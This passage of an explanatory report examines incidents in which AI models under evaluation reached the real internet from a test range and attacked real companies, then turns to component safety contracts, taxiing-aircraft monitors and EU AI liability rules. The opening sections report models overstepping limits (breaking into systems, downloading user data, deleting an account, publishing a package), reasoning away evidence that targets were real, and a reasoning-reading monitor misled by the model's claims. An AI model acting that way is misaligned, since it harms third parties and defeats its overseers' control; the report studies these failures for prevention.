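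Claude models write out their reasoning as they work, so Anthropic could compare what each had written. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet it had reached as simulated. The internal model tested whether its surroundings were real and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, and treated the machines it found as part of the exercise.

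### A fictional company with a real name

Irregular had invented the company for a scenario in which a malicious employee tries to steal data. Irregular says it normally checks that such a name is not already in use, but the check missed a little-known real domain that matched this one.

Irregular says the model's instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the range, and did not direct the model to the real site. Anthropic says its prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. These accounts are compatible because giving a model its target's address does not rule out other places to look. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the intended target before it searched more widely and found the real company. It inferred that the company was in scope because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it.

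The shared name would have been harmless on a closed network. It explains only one of Anthropic's four incidents, since in the other three, the models found real systems without it. A name can also become unsafe after someone checks it, because a new website may start using it, so Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run.

### The prompt as a statement about the network

The line "You do not have internet access" in Anthropic's prompt was a factual claim about machines that Irregular ran, though it reads like part of the instructions. Irregular's settings determined whether the claim was true, and nobody checked the prompt against the settings. The claim was part of the interface between the range and the model, much as the required unit was part of the interface between the Mars orbiter's programs. One attempt to open an outside website from the right machine could have disproved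 it.

A false claim of this kind can be worse than no claim, because it gives the model a way to explain away contrary evidence. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. When security scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

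Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original run one at a time, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1%. The history contained much more than the prompt, however, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the false claim.

The two Opus models don't fit this explanation well, because neither relied on the idea of a simulation. Neither had been told which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic tested this for Opus 4.7 by editing what the model had seen at points in its transcript and letting it continue from there. With no edits, it acted against the real site in about 69% of reruns. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site forbidding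 access cut the figure to 23%, and nearly all of those reruns involved only reading. A note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero.

Anthropic addresses both problems in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. It asks outside testers to state what is in and out of scope, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the claim about access turns out to be false.

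An instruction is still much weaker than a closed network. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope just before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The runs in these incidents went on for more than 1,000 actions, though a rule given at the start might work better than these figures suggest, because the model would read it before committing to a plan.

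But a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July shows that such a rule can also fail. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave models internet access and listed in its prompt the networks that were in scope and several systems that were out of scope. In 19 events, models from OpenAI and another laboratory still went beyond the test, for example by registering accounts with outside services. The institute had not told the models how they could use the internet, and thinks this may have contributed.

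### How the models reacted to signs that the targets were real

In July, Anthropic contrasted the three models it then knew about. Opus 4.7, the oldest, eventually recognised in all four runs that the company's system was real, but this never led it to stop. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The internal model, the newest, stopped after it realised that a machine it had broken into was unrelated to the exercise.

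Anthropic cautioned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. It thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but wanted more tests before concluding that.

Anthropic's later tests give little support to the idea that newer models behave steadily better. When Anthropic restarted the internal model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an exception rather than part of a steady improvement. These rates are probably higher than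 they would be in real use, because the testing software was designed to provoke bad behaviour and models that judged the environment to be simulated were correct.

Recognising that a system might be real also did little to change behaviour. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the signs. Only an explicit label that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica always stopped it from publishing by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of reruns.

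### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and alignment is the extent to which a model behaves as its developers intend. The models had received false information and left the test environment through an open connection. By contrast, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face the same month had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

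Anthropic revised this view in September. It said it should not have relied only on what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing and for taking harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

The operational explanation is right about how the models reached real systems. A closed network would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models were inclined to do. But it doesn't explain Opus 4.7's behaviour well. That model downloaded user data and deleted an account after writing that the website and its users were real, so the false claim about the internet can't explain those steps. When researchers asked who had authorised access to a real company's system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that its actions were not permitted, although the question was leading.

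Anthropic's own software contributed to the January incident. After the early Opus 4.6 cut off its target, it tried to abort the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its harness. The model tried to give up seven more times. When researchers added an instruction that let the internal model end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Sokolsky and colleagues' proposal for monitoring assumptions relies on somebody receiving the alarm. In these runs the model could notice that something was wrong with the test, but it had no working way to report it.

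### One range, four laboratories

OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that its models had also reached the internet from Irregular's range. Their prompt stated that they had no internet access, and they had broken into a real website whose domain matched the fictional company's name. According to *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, Meta confirmed an incident the next day and Google confirmed three on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords or using exposed ones. Google said the model had stopped each time, and gave this as a reason for not announcing the incidents earlier.

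In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that Irregular described the breaches at all four companies as the same issue. She argues that they were therefore mainly a supplier management problem, not four separate cases of a laboratory losing control of a model.

The accounts conflict on several points:

- Constantin writes that Irregular told the laboratories in late July. OpenAI agrees, and gives the date as 29 July. Anthropic says that it found its incidents itself and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular's own account mentions working with one customer before containing the problem, so Anthropic probably told Irregular, which then told the others.
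- Constantin dates the incidents to May. Anthropic's July report dates the earliest to April, and its September study moves that back to January. The internal model's reasoning refers to June 2026 as the apparent date.
- Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its incidents involved a different one. "The same issue" is therefore a better description of the open network than of the shared name.
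- Irregular said it had timed its post to follow public comments from all relevant customers. Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, reported on the post on 17 August, a month before Google confirmed its incidents.

Irregular also says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's July figures give a rate of about 1 in 23,500. Neither figure measures how often a model attacked real systems when it had an open connection. Anthropic's total, for example, covers every run in which Claude could have obtained access.

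The standby navigation unit on Ariane 5 gave no protection because it ran the same software as the active one. Similarly, four laboratories testing separately did not provide four independent checks on Irregular's range. In the TechRadar opinion piece *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, the chief technology officer of Advania UK argues that the industry depends on too few evaluators. However, sharing a supplier meant that a discovery at one laboratory could quickly help the others. Irregular contacted OpenAI two days after Anthropic had raised the problem.

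Before then, Opus 4.7 had found accounts in the real company's system with names such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for capture the flag), which Anthropic suspects other AI models had left. Irregular says models from several customers attacked this site, so a total of the laboratories' separate counts could include the same victim more than once.

Outside confirmation is still limited. A critic quoted by The Record complained that Irregular's post gave no dates, did not say who was responsible for the repairs and contained nothing an outsider could check. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for an initial eight-week investigation with access to transcripts and staff. METR's publication list, which is incomplete and runs to 5 November 2026, does not include a review of these incidents.

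### Was the range a defective part?

The range had an internet connection that it should not have had, so this is not a clear case of sound parts failing together. How closely it fits depends on what Irregular and Anthropic had agreed, and the published accounts do not quote their agreement. Anthropic calls the cause both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration", which suggest different faults. If the agreement required an offline range, Irregular delivered a defective component, like the Mars program that wrote the wrong units. If Irregular thought the exercise allowed internet access and Anthropic thought it did not, the fault was a mismatch between two reasonable designs.

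Irregular's post partly supports each reading. The company calls the access unintentional, which suggests a defect, but it also argues that tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. It promises to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers to prevent "future misunderstandings", which suggests that the existing documents had not settled the matter. Semafor reports that since the incidents, the company has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests.

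Another part of the internal model's incident looks more like a plain mismatch of assumptions. The range shut the target machine down after 24 hours, which is sensible if every run finishes within a day. But Anthropic's runs in these incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The internal model lost access to its target partway through its run and went looking for it.

A conventional testing program that lost its target would normally report an error and stop, but these models looked for another way to finish the task. This enlarges a component's interface in practice, because a model can come to depend on a connection that nobody documented or intended. It also makes successful runs weak evidence that a range is closed. Irregular says the models stayed inside in the vast majority of runs, and those runs would have looked the same whether or not the connection was open.

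### Checks that would have found the open connection

The simplest check was to try to reach the internet from inside the range before each run. Anthropic now requires its partners to verify that a range is isolated before every evaluation. Testing only the model's own machine would have exposed the direct connection that Opus 4.7 used, but it would not have been enough, because the internal model went through its target machines and Mythos 5 used credentials it had found during the exercise. Because a useful test has to follow the routes a model might take, Anthropic also asks partners to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment.

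A fresh search for the domain would have been enough to catch the shared name. Partners must also confirm that an exercise is solvable before they run it, since models tend to look elsewhere when a target is missing. In the internal model's case, that check would have helped only if it had covered the whole run. It would not have helped with the early Opus 4.6, which broke its own target, but testing the abort command might have.

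Time pressure may explain why nobody did more. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Anthropic admits it relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the range.

Monitoring during the runs could have limited the damage. Irregular points out that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, so software that looks for suspicious behaviour flags almost everything. This makes monitoring difficult in tests that allow some internet access. In a range meant to be offline, however, any connection to an outside address is a fault, apart from the link to the model itself. Any such connection could trigger an alarm, with no need to assess whether the model's actions were legitimate.

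A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, itself a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated had led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

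## Contracts that state what a component assumes

After the breaches from its test range, Irregular promised to document each exercise's assumptions with its customers. The car industry already has a formal procedure for this in ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard lets a supplier develop a part before anyone has chosen the vehicle it will go into. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle, and the integrator later checks those assumptions against the actual vehicle. Researchers have expressed the same idea mathematically, and some now apply it to neural networks and to agents built on language models.

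### Safety elements out of context

The standard calls such a part a safety element out of context. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that engineers normally begin with an item, a group of parts that together perform a vehicle function. An item has at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator (a device that moves something). The engineers list the hazards the item could cause, set safety goals, and work out what each part must do to meet them.

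A supplier that sells one part to many customers can't start this way, because it has no item to analyse. It has to assume the safety requirements that a future item will place on the part and the design of whatever surrounds it, then develop and test the part against those assumptions. Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues (2012), in *Safety Element out of Context*, apply the method to software that operates an electric motor, which could be used in power steering or in controls that replace a mechanical linkage with electronics.

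*Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip supplier Microchip's safety documentation, requires the system integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption about how the chip will be used.

Šljivo and colleagues' own case concerns two construction machines with lifting arms. Both use the same software component to move the arm to a preset position. With some invented figures, the process might run as follows:

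1. The supplier decides that a late command could be dangerous, because the arm would keep moving. It assumes that any machine will require the arm to stop within 50 milliseconds of a missed command.
2. It designs the component to do this, and finds that the design works only if the machine's sensor reports the arm's position every 10 milliseconds. It records this as an assumption.
3. It tests the component with such a sensor and delivers the results along with the contract.
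4. The integrator compares the contract with both machines. The small machine's sensor reports every 10 milliseconds, so the test results apply. The large machine's sensor reports every 40, so they don't.

For the large machine, the integrator can fit a faster sensor, have the component changed, or show that the slower sensor is still safe. The integrator also has to check that the requirement the supplier assumed is strict enough for this machine. If the arm is so heavy that it must stop within 20 milliseconds, a component that meets its 50-millisecond requirement is unsafe there.

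Šljivo and colleagues separate the conditions that must hold in every machine from those that describe how the component behaves in only some machines. For example, positioning accuracy might depend on the arm's physical properties. They also note that the standard specifies what information to hand over but gives no guidance on how to capture the assumptions systematically or validate them.

Following the standard also does not prove that the list of assumptions is complete. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that the standard was written with fairly simple safety functions in mind and does not deal adequately with functions that must respond to many different situations. It recommends an explicit argument for completeness, which an auditor can examine by asking whether the manufacturer has considered how people will use the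 system, and whether the supplier has considered how the manufacturer will build the component into that system.

### How contracts combine

*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) sets out a general mathematical theory of contracts that lets an integrator calculate what a set of parts will require and guarantee once they are joined. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the main definitions concisely.

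Let B be the set of all conceivable behaviours of a system, where a behaviour is one complete history of everything in the system that can vary. A component M is the set of behaviours that it allows. The assumption A and the guarantee G are also sets of behaviours. The component meets the contract (A, G) if

M ∩ A ⊆ G,

which means that every behaviour of M that lies within A also lies within G. Joining two components leaves only the behaviours that both allow, so *Pacti* (2023) defines the joined system as M₁ ∩ M₂.

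The rules are simpler if G also includes every behaviour outside A, where the component has promised nothing. Adding these behaviours does not change which components meet the contract. With contracts in this form, C₂ refines C₁ if

A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁.

C₂ allows every environment that C₁ allows and guarantees at least as much. Any component that meets C₂ therefore also meets C₁, so it can replace a part that the integrator chose for meeting C₁.

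Composition gives the contract for two joined parts:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (B \ G)

The joined parts keep both guarantees. They also need both assumptions to hold, except in behaviours outside the combined guarantee G (written B \ G). The surroundings don't have to rule out those behaviours, because they can't occur if both parts are correct. This exception lets one part's guarantee satisfy the other's assumption.

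In a simplified version of the heating system, one sensor sends its reading straight to the controller. The room temperature is always between 5 and 35 degrees.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | None (A₁ is all of B) | It sends the room temperature if its probe is connected, and -1 if it is not |
| Controller | The number it receives is the room temperature | If so, the heater is on exactly when the room is below 18 degrees |

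Suppose both parts are correct. The sensor sends the room temperature while the probe is connected, as the controller assumes, but sends -1 when the probe is disconnected, which breaks that assumption. Sending -1 is therefore outside A₁ ∩ A₂. It is also inside G, since neither part has broken its guarantee, so the exception does not cover it. The combined assumption A therefore excludes it, and the joined system works as promised only if the probe stays connected, a condition that was in neither part's contract.

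The owner of the room wants the heater to be on exactly when the room is below 18 degrees. That is also a contract, and it makes no assumptions. The joined system's contract doesn't refine the owner's because the joined system needs an assumption to meet its guarantee. The integrator can find this out on paper. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) explains that when the refinement does hold, any system built from parts that meet their own contracts also meets the owner's contract.

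The integrator might now buy a controller that also accepts -1 and responds by switching the heater off. Its contract refines the old controller's, and the joined system no longer needs the probe to stay connected. But the system still doesn't meet the owner's contract, because a cold room with a disconnected probe would stay cold. The algebra can show that a reading is missing, but to fix the problem the integrator needs a second probe or the owner's agreement to a weaker contract.

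### A network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline

The heater example depends on someone being able to write down what the sensor guarantees. Nobody can do this for a neural network that interprets camera images, or for the captioning system's models. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead calculated what the rest of the system needs from the network's outputs to stay safe.

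*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) takes as its example an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the angle of its nose to that line, from camera images. A conventional controller uses the two estimates to steer left, right or straight ahead. To count as safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

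Other teams had studied the same network as outsiders. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing gave the network to researchers at Berkeley without describing the training images, so they did not know in advance where it was likely to fail. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that the network sometimes mistook other runway markings for the centreline. It also traced a left-right imbalance to the camera's position on the right wing.

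Păsăreanu and colleagues needed neither the training images nor the network's weights to derive their assumption. They proceeded in six steps:

1. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as a diagram of states, with arrows for the events that lead from one state to another. They left out the camera and the network.
2. They checked that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is right. It did, so any remaining danger had to come from wrong estimates.
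3. They then let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and marked every state in which the aircraft breaks a safety limit as an error.
4. Working backwards, they also marked the states from which the aircraft could reach an error before the network has a chance to give another estimate.
5. They grouped together states that the same sequence of estimates could lead to. If any state in a group was an error, they treated the whole group as one.
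6. They removed the errors. The sequences of estimates that were still possible made up the assumption.

The result is called the weakest assumption because it rules out only what it must. One version uses both the estimates and the aircraft's true position, and a camera and network satisfy it if and only if the whole system is safe. An aircraft in operation may have no independent source for its true position, so the researchers also derived a version that uses only the estimates. That version can be stricter, but a monitor can check it during operation.

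The simplest model divides the distance into three zones and the angle into three, which gives nine possible estimates. Suppose the aircraft starts in the middle, pointing straight ahead, and the network wrongly reports that it has drifted left. The controller steers right, which leaves the aircraft right of centre and pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and steering right again would turn it too far. The assumption therefore allows only the three estimates that make the controller steer left. If the network produces any of the other six, the monitor aborts the operation.

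Only one of those three estimates is correct, but the other two are harmless because the controller responds to all three in the same way. The researchers also used the version with true positions to write a rule for each position, listing the acceptable estimates. Engineers can test the network on single images against these rules, and the researchers' industry partner was using the rules to help write requirements for the network.

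The monitors stayed small even when the researchers divided the distance much more finely:

| Possible estimates | States in the model of controller and aircraft | States in the monitor | Time to derive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 seconds |
| 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 seconds |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 seconds |

To learn how often a monitor would interrupt the aircraft, the researchers ran the network on 11,108 images and used its error rates in a probabilistic model. They used the model to confirm that the monitored system never broke a safety limit. But the chance of an abort approached 100% as the aircraft taxied for longer. With a more accurate network, it rose much more slowly.

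According to the published error rates, when the aircraft was left of centre, the network estimated 68% of the time that it was in the middle. With these rates, the nine-estimate model gives about an 8% chance that the monitor aborts by the second estimate. This figure is not a forecast for a real aircraft, because each sideways step in the model covers a third of the safe width. But it shows that a monitor that guarantees safety can still abort too often for the system to be usable.

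The method also requires that engineers can model the controller and the aircraft's motion, that the network has a manageable number of outputs, and that aborting is itself safe. Less obviously, it depends on the monitor tracking the aircraft's position correctly. The smallest monitor has seven states, which correspond to the seven positions that the aircraft can safely reach. The monitor never receives the true position, so in effect it calculates the position from the starting point and the commands since then. If the aircraft starts somewhere else, or slides on a wet surface, the calculated position will be wrong and the guarantee will no longer apply. Păsăreanu and colleagues have replaced an assumption about a network that nobody can fully describe with one about how an aircraft moves. This is progress because engineers understand aircraft motion much better, but someone still has to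 check the new assumption.

### Properties that add up and properties that do not

Suppliers often advertise a property of a component, such as privacy or fairness, without a full contract. Whether the property still holds after integration depends on whether there is a rule for how it combines across components.

Differential privacy has a simple contract. It limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients with diabetes and their average age, each with an epsilon of 0.5 and its own independent noise. One patient's data can change the probability of either result by a factor of at most about 1.65. For the pair,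 the factor is at most 1.65 × 1.65, or about 2.72, which corresponds to an epsilon of 1. The epsilons add up this way whatever the two statistics are. A supplier can therefore state its epsilon without knowing what else the hospital will publish, although somebody has to keep track of the total epsilon.

Fairness has no such general rule. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed that classifiers that are each fair can form an unfair system. Suppose an employer uses two screening programs, and 100 people apply from each of two towns. Each program passes 50 people from each town, so each is fair in the sense of equal pass rates. Both programs pass the same 50 people from the first town, but one passes 50 people from the second town and the other passes the remaining 50. If the employer interviews only those who pass both, it will interview 50 people from the first town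 and nobody from the second.

Dwork and Ilvento also showed that components that look unfair can combine into a fair system. If one program passes 60% of applicants from the first town and 40% from the second, and another does the reverse, an employer who picks one of them at random for each applicant will pass 50% from each town on average. They describe general ways to build fair combinations, but the integrator has to design for this, and the suppliers' pass rates are not enough to do so because they do not show which people passed.

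Reliability is in between. The four parts that each worked 90% of the time gave a working system 66% of the time because their failures were independent. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 60%, if no two parts ever fail at the same time, to 90%, if they always fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) aims to certify the combined reliability of several AI agents without assuming independence. Agents built on the same language model may well make the same mistakes, much as both of Ariane's navigation units failed on the same input.

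Such bounds are still valid only if each part's figure holds for the inputs that part receives inside the system, and the image classifier's test score did not hold for those inputs.

### Interface templates for AI components

A less mathematical approach is to give suppliers a form to fill in. Engineers already use interface control documents, which list details such as a part's voltages, data formats and permitted temperatures. AI developers have model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended use, its training and test data, and its performance in different conditions. *Towards an Interface Description Template for Reusing AI-enabled Systems* (Shadab and Salado, 2020) proposed combining the two kinds of document for machines that contain AI.

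Their template keeps the usual entries for hardware and software and includes the model card. It adds entries on how the component adapts to change, how it handles noise, what feedback it needs, how people may interact with it, and how its maker verified it. One entry covers how the other parts of the system filter or transform input from the outside world before it reaches the component, which is the information the image classifier's integrator needed.

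Shadab and Salado give a good reason for recording this in advance: an AI component in unsuitable surroundings may keep running without signalling a fault, so people discover the problem late. But they presented the template as ongoing work, with no completed example and no test of whether it prevents mistakes. Many of its entries are also too broad to check. An integrator can do little with an entry for "sensitivity level" unless the supplier says what the model is sensitive to and how strongly. "Trained only on images taken in clear weather" is much more useful, because the integrator can compare it with the weather at the airport.

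### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The main objection to these contracts is that they cover only the assumptions somebody thought to write down. This objection was central to the dispute over whether a written precondition would have saved Ariane 5. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), which grew out of work for a US national security commission, says that systems made of several parts often fail because of assumptions nobody had challenged.

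One reply is to derive the assumptions automatically. In the taxiing study, nobody had to think of the rule that the aircraft must steer left after an unnecessary turn to the right. But a derivation can only produce assumptions about things in the model. If the engineers who modelled the heater had left out the possibility of a disconnected probe, no calculation would have produced the assumption that the probe stays connected.

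Another approach is to monitor the system at run time. The monitors that Sokolsky and colleagues proposed, like the one for the aircraft, check particular assumptions, so somebody must first state or derive them. Horvitz and colleagues also recommend watching for general changes in a system's performance and in the data it receives. This can reveal a problem that nobody predicted, but not its cause, and it can miss a mismatch that was there from the start. Michigan's hospital could have monitored the sepsis model's inputs for years without learning that Epic had counted sepsis cases differently.

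Testers can also try to break assumptions on purpose. Horvitz and colleagues advise them to stress the interfaces between parts with extreme values and unusual patterns of use. Testing the heater with very high, very low and missing readings could expose the -1 convention even if the testers had never heard of it. Suppliers' conformance tests, such as Moonshot's for its hosts, also find some undocumented mismatches.

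None of these methods finds every hidden assumption. Horvitz and colleagues accept that people will sometimes join systems in ways their developers never expected, for example when two allied armed forces connect their equipment at short notice. No test during development can cover such a case, so they suggest relying more on monitoring the combined system while it runs.

The objection is therefore correct, and other checks are needed, but contracts are still worth including. In several of the earlier cases, somebody knew the relevant fact. Ariane's engineers had discussed the range of horizontal bias, and Epic knew how it had identified sepsis. Writing such facts where the integrator will compare them with the new setting takes little effort, though it doesn't address assumptions that nobody has noticed.

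### Contracts for language-model agents

Agents are harder to write contracts for than a taxiing controller. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* notes that a programmer specifies an agent's behaviour largely in prompts, and that the agent may act differently each time it runs. The paper builds on an earlier framework by Bhardwaj, in which software checks an agent's contract as it runs and can start a recovery procedure. The framework uses a probabilistic standard, so the agent does not have to keep the contract every time.

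Other researchers apply contracts only to the actions an agent takes through its tools, which software can record exactly. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that compares the sequence of an agent's tool calls with a contract written in formal logic. In its example of an agent that handles refunds, the contract assumes that a separate policy service provides valid authorisation information, and guarantees that the agent will issue refunds only within the authorised limit. An agent that exceeds a valid limit has broken its guarantee, but if the service provided invalid information, the assumption has failed and the repair is needed outside the agent.

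Some duties take time to complete. For example, a contract might require that every refund request eventually receives a reply. ContrAgent treats that contract as still active until the reply arrives, because the agent has not yet broken it. But such contracts cover only what they mention, so an agent could satisfy a limit on refund amounts while refunding the wrong customer.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) assumes nothing about the agent. In ordinary software, a contract can include conditions on the component, because engineers can in principle find out how it behaves. Here the contract covers only the finished work, and a separate checker that the agent cannot reach decides whether to accept it. For example, an agent might write a program, and the checker might run tests that the agent cannot edit. But people write these checks by hand for all sorts of work, and checks can be wrong, as the monitor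 was when it missed most of Mythos 5's attack. The paper therefore treats the checker as something that needs measuring too.

Even a perfect checker relies on a description of the world that may be inaccurate. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a spending limit. A proof can show that every payment the agent records is within the limit, but it cannot rule out extra fees charged by the service the agent paid. To rule those out, somebody has to establish that the records match the actual charges. The paper proposes that the parties agree on which of the remaining assumptions they accept, who is responsible for each one, and what happens if it is false.

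## How the law divides responsibility between component makers and integrators

Companies can agree by contract which of them is responsible for a false assumption, but a person hurt by their product is not a party to that contract. The law then has to settle what the companies should have told each other and which of them pays. The European Union has separate laws for these two questions. In the United States, state courts decide who pays mostly by using rules they developed for physical parts.

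An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A supplier sells access to a general-purpose language model. The supplier states in the documentation that it tested the model on medical text in English, French and German, and that the model's accuracy in other languages is unknown. A software firm builds the model into a triage product, which reads what patients write on arriving at an emergency department and ranks them by urgency. The firm sells the product to a hospital in Lisbon without testing it in Portuguese. A man describes the early signs of a heart attack in Portuguese, the product ranks him as non-urgent, and he suffers lasting heart damage while he waits. The product would have ranked the same description in English as urgent. The supplier had promised nothing about the model's accuracy in Portuguese, so the model still performed as documented.

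### Who counts as the provider

The EU's AI Act sets duties that companies must meet before anyone is hurt. The heaviest apply to high-risk systems, including those that sort emergency patients. These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The triage firm does this, so it is the provider from the start. It has to manage the system's risks and make the system accurate enough for its purpose, and it can hardly show that accuracy without testing the system in Portuguese.

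Other companies can become providers through what they do with an existing system. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways:

- putting their own name on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifying a high-risk system;
- changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

If the hospital had used a general-purpose chatbot to rank patients, without the triage firm, it would probably have become the provider in the third way. The chatbot's maker would then have had to help the hospital comply, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. Under the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

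Article 25(4) requires the triage firm and its supplier to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies that require such an agreement. The paragraph exempts free and open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models. A firm that downloads a general-purpose model's weights would therefore need an agreement with the publisher, which may not know the firm exists.

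These duties do not apply yet, so nobody can have enforced Article 25. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys.

### What model makers must tell builders

The duties of general-purpose model makers have applied since 2 August 2025, whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk product. Under *Article 53*, paragraph 1(b), a maker must give integrators documentation that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and helps them meet their own obligations. The maker may still protect its trade secrets. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum content:

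- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, its licence and its acceptable-use policies;
- its release date, methods of distribution, architecture and number of parameters;
- how it interacts with other hardware and software, and which software versions are relevant;
- the technical means needed to integrate it, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
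- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the maker curated it.

Full answers could have prevented some of the hosting faults, such as the one caused by the undeclared template parameter that Kimi K2 needed. But the list has no entry for test results, error rates or known failure modes. In the invented case, the entry on data might show that the supplier had tested no Portuguese medical text, but not how badly the model handles it. An integrator could argue that it can't have a good understanding of a model's limitations without that information. The argument is reasonable because Article 53 makes the good understanding and the minimum list separate requirements.

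Makers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. According to The Decoder, its Model Documentation Form covers the model's architecture, design, training methods, data sources and energy consumption. Some entries are only for regulators. The entries The Decoder lists describe how the supplier made the model, but the triage firm most needed to know how well it worked on Portuguese. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) adds that signatories may need to consider market and technological developments to keep the information useful to integrators.

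An integrator that trains the model further may take on some of these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that companies that modify a model do not automatically become its provider. Under the Code, those that do become providers have to document only their changes. Davis and colleagues still consider it unclear how much modification triggers legal obligations.

The European Commission has been able to fine model makers only since 2 August 2026, and no fine under Article 53 had been reported by early October. Two days before its powers began, it published *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Integrators can use this channel to report a model maker that withholds required information. The Commission keeps complaints confidential but does not accept anonymous ones, and an integrator may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends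 on.

### Compensation for the injured man

Neither article entitles the man in Lisbon to compensation. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people like him, but later withdrew it. Mozilla (2025) expects the withdrawal to leave businesses and consumers with different liability rules across 27 countries.

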